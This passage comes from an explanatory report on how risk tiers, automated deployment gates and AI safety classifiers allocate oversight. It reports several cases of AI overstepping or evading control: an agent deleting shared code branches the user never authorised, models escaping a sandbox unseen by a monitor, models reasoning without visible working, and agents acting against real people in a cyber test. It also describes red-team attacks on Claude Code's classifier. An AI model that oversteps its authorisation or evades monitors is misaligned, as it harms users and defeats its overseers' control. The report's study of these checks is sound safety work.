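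The level determines the safeguards. The table follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Public notice that the system is in use | None | Yes | Yes, with published documentation | Yes, with published documentation |
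| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Special approval before use | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability.

Two of the scoring rules can move a system down a level. One requires a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the lowest-scoring option, so a team that never investigated a risk can score lower than one that found it. The other takes 15% off the risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. For example, a system that scores 98 points (58%) is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 83 points (49%), which puts it at Level II, where the 2023 text requires neither a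 human final decision nor special approval. The lower level may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department gets the points for reporting them.

On 3 April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 (AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, 2025), which replaced the previous administration's multi-tier system with a single "high-impact" category (ML Strategies, 2025). The category includes AI used for decisions about civil rights, health and safety, and access to housing, credit or jobs. According to the National Law Review, agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, ensure human oversight, offer remedies or appeals, and stop using any system that falls short. Agencies had a year to document compliance.

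An agency can also waive these practices for a particular system, but it must then track the waiver, report it to the budget office and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. This creates a public record that a high-impact system lacks full safeguards, but an agency that classifies the system as ordinary doesn't need a waiver. IAPP reports that the classification depends on whether the system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Because a decision can have more than one principal basis, this test is harder to avoid than New York City's, under which an employer can avoid an audit by giving another factor equal weight. Officials can still disagree about whether a score is a principal basis when they consider it alongside two documents.

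The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. American banks are to match their effort to a model's "materiality", which combines its purpose with how much business depends on it. Each bank classifies its own models, and if it decides that one is immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. More important models warrant "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed.

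The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, though KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about both. The guidance defines model risk as possible financial harm, and exposure as importance to the bank's business. A model for a tiny loan product could therefore count as immaterial even if it wrongly refuses hundreds of people who have nowhere else to borrow. Fair-lending law would still apply to the model.

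### The tier becomes the line to avoid

When a system's tier determines how much review it gets, a project team can save work by getting its system into a lower tier. In the example, if one of the day's ten high-risk cases ends up in the low tier, the agency loses about $2,100 of expected protection a day, which is more than reviewing all 90 medium-risk cases provides.

Under the Canadian directive, the official responsible for the assessment is normally the one who runs the program that will use the system. Outside experts are supposed to correct for this. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they first check whether the assessment answers support the assigned level, and pause the review if they find discrepancies. But only systems at Level II or above get a peer review, so a department that wrongly rates a Level II system as Level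 I avoids the experts who would have noticed the error. The department also chooses the experts, though it must look for conflicts of interest, including payment.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a machine-learning system for the employment insurance workload at 30 points, about 18% of the maximum. That makes it Level I, so it needs no peer review, no notice and no human involvement in its decisions. The rating may well be right, since the system sorts a workload rather than refusing claims, but this peer review process will not test it.

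Nobody seems to have published an audit of how often Canadian departments, US agencies or banks choose the wrong tier. Participants in a review of the Canadian directive asked the Treasury Board Secretariat to improve the quality of the assessments and examine whether existing requirements work, according to a summary on GCcollab, a government collaboration site. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that early assessments were often left to IT departments, whose staff might know little about law or social impacts. The closest measurement is GAO's comparison of risk ratings for federal technology investments. When auditors disagreed with an agency, they nearly always found more risk. Officials were rating their own projects there too, although the ratings were not AI tiers.

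The most direct remedy is to let someone outside the project set the tier. A central office has no launch date to meet, but it may rate risks too high, because people will blame it for a disaster and not for wasted review time. If the office moved all 90 medium-risk cases into the high tier, each of the 100 cases there would get 10.8 minutes of review, and the agency would prevent about $17,000 of losses a day instead of $23,200.

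Random checks of the bottom tier can find systems or cases that don't belong there. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a study of how to divide human effort when AI assesses scientific papers, recommends full reviews of a random fraction of cases because an AI's errors are correlated. Unlike a tired caseworker who misreads one bank statement, a model that mistakes a single insurance payment for monthly income will probably do so every time. The less people review, the longer this can continue.

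If one high-risk case a day were misplaced among some 900 low-risk ones, the agency would need about 125 working days, or six months, to have an even chance of drawing one at five full reviews a day. It could find one sooner by checking only whether each case belongs in its tier. If that check takes two minutes, the agency could cover 30 cases in the same hour and have an even chance of finding a misplaced one within a month.

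Tiers also go out of date. Canadian departments must complete the assessment during design and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. An agency could also change tiers after an incident. For example, if a successful appeal reveals a $20,000 loss from a low-tier decision, all decisions of that kind would move to a higher tier until someone finds out what went wrong.

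### What an expected loss leaves out

Average losses are a poor guide to catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose a system has made 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the agency can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below 3 in 100,000 per decision. If a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the expected loss per decision could be anything from nothing to $30,000, so the system could belong in the lowest tier or well above the highest. Even with a better estimate, the average would be an incomplete guide, because an agency can absorb a bad week of ordinary errors but may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

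AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) proposes safeguards for advanced AI comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. These include mandatory safety cases, in which the operator must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough to run. Putting the burden of proof on the operator makes sense where no one can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A safety case would be excessive for a system that sorts mail, so somebody still has to decide which systems could cause a catastrophe. This is easier than estimating the probability, because it depends mostly on what the system can do.

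Small harms to many people raise a different problem. The 900 low-risk decisions produce 4.5 errors a day, or about 1,100 over 250 working days a year. The formula includes those losses, but under it no single case is worth a minute of review. It also values a $100 loss the same for everyone, although $100 may be a week's food for one applicant and a minor annoyance for another. Where the errors have a common cause, fixing the model once would help more than reviewing cases, so the agency should compare the cost of a fix with the year's total loss.

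An impact assessment can omit a kind of harm altogether, and a department can't weigh a harm that the assessment leaves out. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the impact assessment for Canada's visa-triage system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The system sorts visitor-visa applications by risk, which affects how officers handle them afterwards. The paper found that waiting and uncertainty mattered a great deal to applicants but that the assessment did not capture them adequately. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and people with long delays probably post more, but the evidence is enough to show that an assessment can miss a harm in this way.

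Critics also suspect that "proportionate" review often just means less review. The bank guidance gives some support to this suspicion, since it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, but only after the problem has arisen.

In the example, the 780 minutes of review outside the high-risk tier prevent nearly $1,800 in losses a day, so they are worth paying for as long as they cost less than about $2.30 each. A manager could still propose cutting them, because the 300 minutes spent on high-risk cases produce 92% of the benefit. A simple way to tell reallocation from a cut is to check whether review time rose in the top tier when it fell in the bottom one.

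### A minimum for each person

A floor of rights, meaning protections that apply at every tier, could include notice that software was involved, a reason for the decision, a way to correct wrong facts, and human review on request. Canada already requires testing, monitoring and recourse at every level. But the 2023 text requires no notice at Level I, so people can challenge a decision at that level but may not know that software helped to make it. The US memo includes remedies and appeals only in its practices for high-impact systems.

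After Canada's ArriveCAN border app sent travellers erroneous quarantine notices, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada set out what institutions should do when automated processes generate information about people. The measures in *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) include rigorous testing before release, human intervention in high-impact decisions, and "effective and timely correction and recourse for individuals". Testing and human intervention may prevent most errors, but only correction and recourse help a traveller who has already received a wrong notice.

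The main argument for such a floor is fairness. A person who wrongly loses $100 has a claim to a correction, and that claim is no weaker because someone else stands to lose $50,000. In the allocation problem, the floor is a fixed commitment that the agency meets before it divides the remaining minutes among cases according to expected loss.

Letting applicants object can also be an efficient way to find errors, because they know their own circumstances. Suppose a third of the people with wrong low-risk decisions object, which is 1.5 a day, and three people a day object to decisions that were right. At 12 minutes each, reviewing their cases takes 54 minutes a day and leads to about one correction. The random sample takes an hour and corrects one error every three months or so.

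However, objections can't replace the sample. People rarely complain about mistakes in their favour, and few of those who lose out appeal, as the American insurance cases showed. Applicants who are ill or can't read the letter may be the least likely to appeal. But the floor limits the damage when a case is in the wrong tier. A family that loses its disability support as a result can call the agency the same week, instead of waiting six months for a random check to find the error.

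## Automated checks built into the workflow

The welfare agency's reviewers can read only a small part of what the model recommends, however well the agency divides their time. Software can do some of the checking at a gate, a point in the workflow where a release or an action can't go ahead until a check passes. A cash machine, for example, pays out only after the customer enters the right PIN, and the same step writes the bank's log entry, so nobody has to fill in a form confirming the check.

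An automated gate produces its record by running the check, so nobody can sign for a check that never happened. But the check can still be worthless, since a test with a limit so loose that every version passes would also produce a perfect log.

### One update, from registration to rollback

Suppose the provider sends the agency a new version of the benefits model. The agency's deployment software passes applications only to models with a register entry that names an owner, a purpose and a risk tier. An office that forgets to register a model finds out the same morning, because it gets no recommendations. (This does nothing about a caseworker who opens a free chatbot in her browser.)

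The software then runs the test from the agency's impact assessment on 300 past applications from eligible people. The new version wrongly refuses 14 of them, more than the limit of 8, so the release stops. The provider finds that the model now treats seasonal pay as year-round income, and fixes the error. The agency tests the repaired version on 300 fresh applications, because the provider could have tuned it to the old ones, and it wrongly refuses 6. The test runs in minutes once senior staff have prepared the answers.

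Because the model is in the high tier, the software next sends the head of benefits a request for approval and shows her the errors by type of applicant. It does not accept approval from anyone on the project team. The software would skip this step for a system that sorts mail.

Once the new version is live, the software logs the model version, the recommendation and the attachments the caseworker opened. No letter can go out until this log entry exists.

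The new version starts with a tenth of the applications, or 40 a day, while the old one handles the rest. The old version recommends refusing 20% of applicants, so the agency expects about 40 refusals among the new version's first 200 applications. If there are 55 or more, the software automatically returns to the old version. This would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the refusal rate were unchanged, and about 80% of the time if it had risen to 30%.

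A rollback prevents further errors, but it can't take back a letter that an applicant has already read. The agency could hold the trial's refusals for five days, or have caseworkers decide those cases from scratch. Monitoring after the fact is enough when someone can undo the harm, but other actions need a check beforehand.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode in Claude Code checks individual actions before they run. Anthropic lets the agent read files and search text without a check, because neither changes anything. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because the developer can see and reverse those edits later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a language model that in March 2026 was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

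The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. As a result, if the agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including the explanations and file contents, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. When it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

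The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, running untrusted code, and bypassing review on shared systems. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project's code. The user may have meant only the local copies, but the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, which auto mode would block.

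By August, Anthropic had added "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. The classifier should never approve these actions, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

After an ordinary block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the program stops instead.

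The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged and releases most of it. Anthropic's March tests gave these results:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
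| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the classifier better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, raising d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6 by the signal-detection formulas. It also moves the threshold towards approval, with c rising from about −0.1 to 0.8. These values are rough because they combine two different sets of actions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from 9% to 30%.

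Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. The company built auto mode mainly for people who had switched the checks off, and writes that it is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

### What the production figures can support

For its August announcement, Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live company database. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate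 at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions of each kind it flagged. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have done slightly worse despite its lower percentage.

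Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on the vendor's blog, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends this. Manual sessions may therefore contain more serious harm partly because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. Auto mode sessions probably run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage, which may bias the comparison against auto mode. The size of both effects is unknown. The sample also includes only accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

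In a randomised comparison, Anthropic would randomly assign users to a mode, and graders who didn't know the mode would count serious harm across all of the users' sessions. The two groups would then differ only by chance in what they worked on and how careful they were. The company could have done this in August by changing the default for a random half of its users a month before the rest.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had kept from Anthropic. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets. On the hidden attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.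 This is good evidence that the classifier had improved and not just memorised Apollo's examples. But Apollo built the attacks to find weak points, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary work, and nobody tested human reviewers on the same attacks for comparison.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off. For three models, that would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

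Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its session records, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. It could be, but at the March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial. To interpret the figure, somebody would have to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

### Gates in the approval of cloud services

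FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, is building automated checks into regulatory compliance. Its new scheme, 20x, replaces hundreds of written descriptions of security measures with "Key Security Indicators", according to AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators*. Providers automate the checks for these indicators. For example, a provider that used to write "administrators log in with a second factor" could run a daily query that lists every administrator account without one.

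In the first pilot, FedRAMP (2025) asked providers to automate the checks, have an independent assessor examine their approach, and then show FedRAMP how they had done it. The scheme also ties failed checks to vulnerability reporting, according to Bright Defense's *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation*. The provider then has to deal with a failure that a yearly report might have left out.

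The first pilot drew 26 complete submissions, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, but the programme reviewed only 13 before the pilot ended. Some were excellent and others "terribly confusing". A second pilot, with stricter security requirements, received 14 qualifying submissions. The first approvals came in March 2026, and six more providers had been approved by 27 April.

FedRAMP reports that reviews went faster when providers defined in advance what would count as a failure and when assessors read the code behind the checks. Participants were glad to stop racing to finish paperwork just before an audit. But the assessors were unsure how deeply and broadly to test. The scope of testing matters because the daily query finds only accounts in the systems it covers, and a provider could leave out an old server where nobody uses a second factor.

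The pilots are good evidence that a regulator can get companies to replace descriptions with automated tests. They are weaker evidence that security improved, because FedRAMP was assessing its own programme and the recaps don't compare breaches under the old and new schemes. The indicators also test cloud security, where many requirements have a definite right answer, rather than whether an AI model makes fair decisions.

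### When the checker shares the system's blind spots

If one AI model checks another, both may make the same mistakes. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, argues that the two are often the same underlying model with different instructions, so they are likely to share faults. Auto mode is open to this objection because one Claude model checks another.

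Two checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent. But if the second checker also misses nine in ten of the actions that the first one misses, the pair still misses 9%, so the second checker adds very little.

Running the same checker again may not help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined AI-written tests for computer code, including some faulty tests that failed correct code. Generating more tests independently did not reliably expose the faulty ones. Telling the AI reviewer to look for whatever the existing tests left out increased the number of defects it found from 33 to 67 out of 110, but also its false-alarm rate on correct code, by 20.7 percentage points.

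It is better to combine checks that work differently. Auto mode does this to some extent, because the classifier doesn't receive the explanations that might mislead it. A limit on access goes further, because an agent with no password for the payment system can't make a payment there, however badly the classifier judges its request. Adding a person is less reliable, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped few of the classifier's misses.

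Monitoring may also get worse as the monitored models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

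According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, even though they would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning therefore has less to read, even on hard problems.

AISI also told models to escape a simulated sandbox, which restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

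Auto mode's classifier also judges actions without reading the agent's reasoning, so the sandbox result is relevant to it, though AISI tested a different monitor. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, but a company can't assume that a catch rate measured on one model will hold for the next. It should retest the monitor on each new model and rely more on access limits where a miss would be serious.

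AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It kept them paused until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. It was ready to resume most of its evaluations by the start of October.

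### Vendors' own tests and rules that software can't express

Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, and it produced most of the measurements that favour the classifier. The Futurium post compares this kind of arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid for their own ratings and regulators accepted the results. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the measurements false. Anthropic also published an unfavourable result, the classifier's 17% miss rate.

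A customer can reduce its dependence on the vendor by running its own seeded tests and keeping the cases secret, as Apollo did with its second set of attacks. Regulators can require an independent assessor to examine each provider's checks, as FedRAMP does. The customer or assessor needs to measure false alarms as well as misses.

Automation can also narrow what an organisation checks. Developers often give coding agents security rules in plain language, and *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimated what share of these rules Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce. An automated count gave 16.6%, but comparison with human judgements suggested that this was too high. A permission can block a particular command or folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains. Similarly, FedRAMP 20x aims to automate validation of at least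 80% of security requirements, according to Telos' *FedRAMP 20X* (2026), so up to a fifth may still need other evidence.

A trained classifier can check some rules that a permission can't express, but it makes mistakes and may not recognise kinds of harm that nobody described to it. The benefits agency can automatically test how often its model refuses eligible people, but tests on old applications won't reveal that the new refusal letter frightens people out of appealing. The agency should list what its automated checks don't cover and assign each item to a named person, or staff will assume that nothing is wrong whenever all the checks pass.

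### Who answers for a check, and who watches it

When several automated checks approve a harmful action, each team can blame another team's check. This may be a weaker legal defence than it seems. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has reminded firms using AI agents that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

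Responsibility is harder to assign inside the firm. The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is fair for the commands he checks by hand, but less fair to a developer whose agent works from ten in the evening until five in the morning, as one did at the self-driving company Nuro, because nobody is there to see the commands. Blaming that developer would repeat the shift of accountability that Green criticised in courts and agencies. People should instead be responsible for what they control. The developer is responsible for the task he gave the agent and the access he allowed it. Someone also has to be responsible for the gate's settings, with the authority to tighten them and halt releases. The log should record which version of the check approved each action.

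People may also stop paying attention to the checker. With auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. When three blocks in a row bring the user back, she is like Bainbridge's operators: she has to judge commands from a session she hasn't been following, and she may have had little recent practice. For some tasks, it would be safer to end the session and have the agent submit a written plan before it restarts.

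The agency can make silent failures of its gates easier to notice by regularly submitting a model version with a known fault. If the gate lets it through, all releases stop until somebody finds out why. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* recommends deciding in advance which events should bring more human scrutiny, such as a new model version, a rise in overrides or complaints, or an unexpected difference between groups of customers. The extra scrutiny then doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem while the dashboard shows that everything is normal.

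### Designs that support human attention

To counter reviewer fatigue, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi instead propose designing the work so that people can stay alert and competent. Some of their measures add deliberate friction. At a high-stakes moment, the screen might display the question "what evidence would change your mind?" or show several courses of action instead of one recommendation to accept. Reviewers could also choose when to see the AI's answer, or work without it.

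Mitchell and colleagues suggest organisational measures, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes supervision among several people. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying work without AI, and they would not benefit from the approvals they give. Managers would drop targets that reward sheer output. A reviewer who missed a seeded error would be given a break, a different task or retraining.

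These proposals draw on research on automation, attention and interface design, though a few are new. Mitchell and colleagues did not test them all together on people who supervise agents. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, and warn that monitoring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. The evidence for the individual measures is uneven. Seeded tests at airports support shorter stretches of work, but physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did no better than the others.

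The proposals overlap with auto mode more than the debate suggests. Mitchell and colleagues also want machines to check whatever needs no judgement and people to focus on fewer decisions. They would have people review related actions together after the agent finishes a unit of work. Claude Code's users seem to find larger decisions easier to engage with, since they reject plans far more often than single prompts.

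The right approach depends on how many decisions there are, whether anyone can define a wrong decision in advance, whether the result is reversible, and whether a person has information that the machine lacks.

| Task | What suits it |
|---|---|
| Confirming that a model has a register entry and a recent test result | An automatic gate, because the answer is yes or no |
| Routine commands from a coding agent | A classifier and access limits, because there are too many for a person to read |
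| An agent's plan before a long task | A person, because the user knows what she wants |
| Changes to live production systems | Automatic checks first, then a rested person who reads each change |
| Messages to colleagues or customers | A person, because the sender knows the relationship and can't unsend the message |
| Refusing disability support | A caseworker who reads the file, with automatic checks for missing documents and wrong sums |

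Engineers already divide their work in roughly this way. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but personally reviews the comments Claude drafts on colleagues' code. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

The agency can also test its automatic gates on applications that caseworkers decide without AI for practice. If each of the three caseworkers decides ten of these a week, at 12 minutes each, the work takes two of her 30 reviewing hours. By the next quarterly update, the agency will have about 390 such applications, and senior staff can check the eligible ones to build the next test set of 300.
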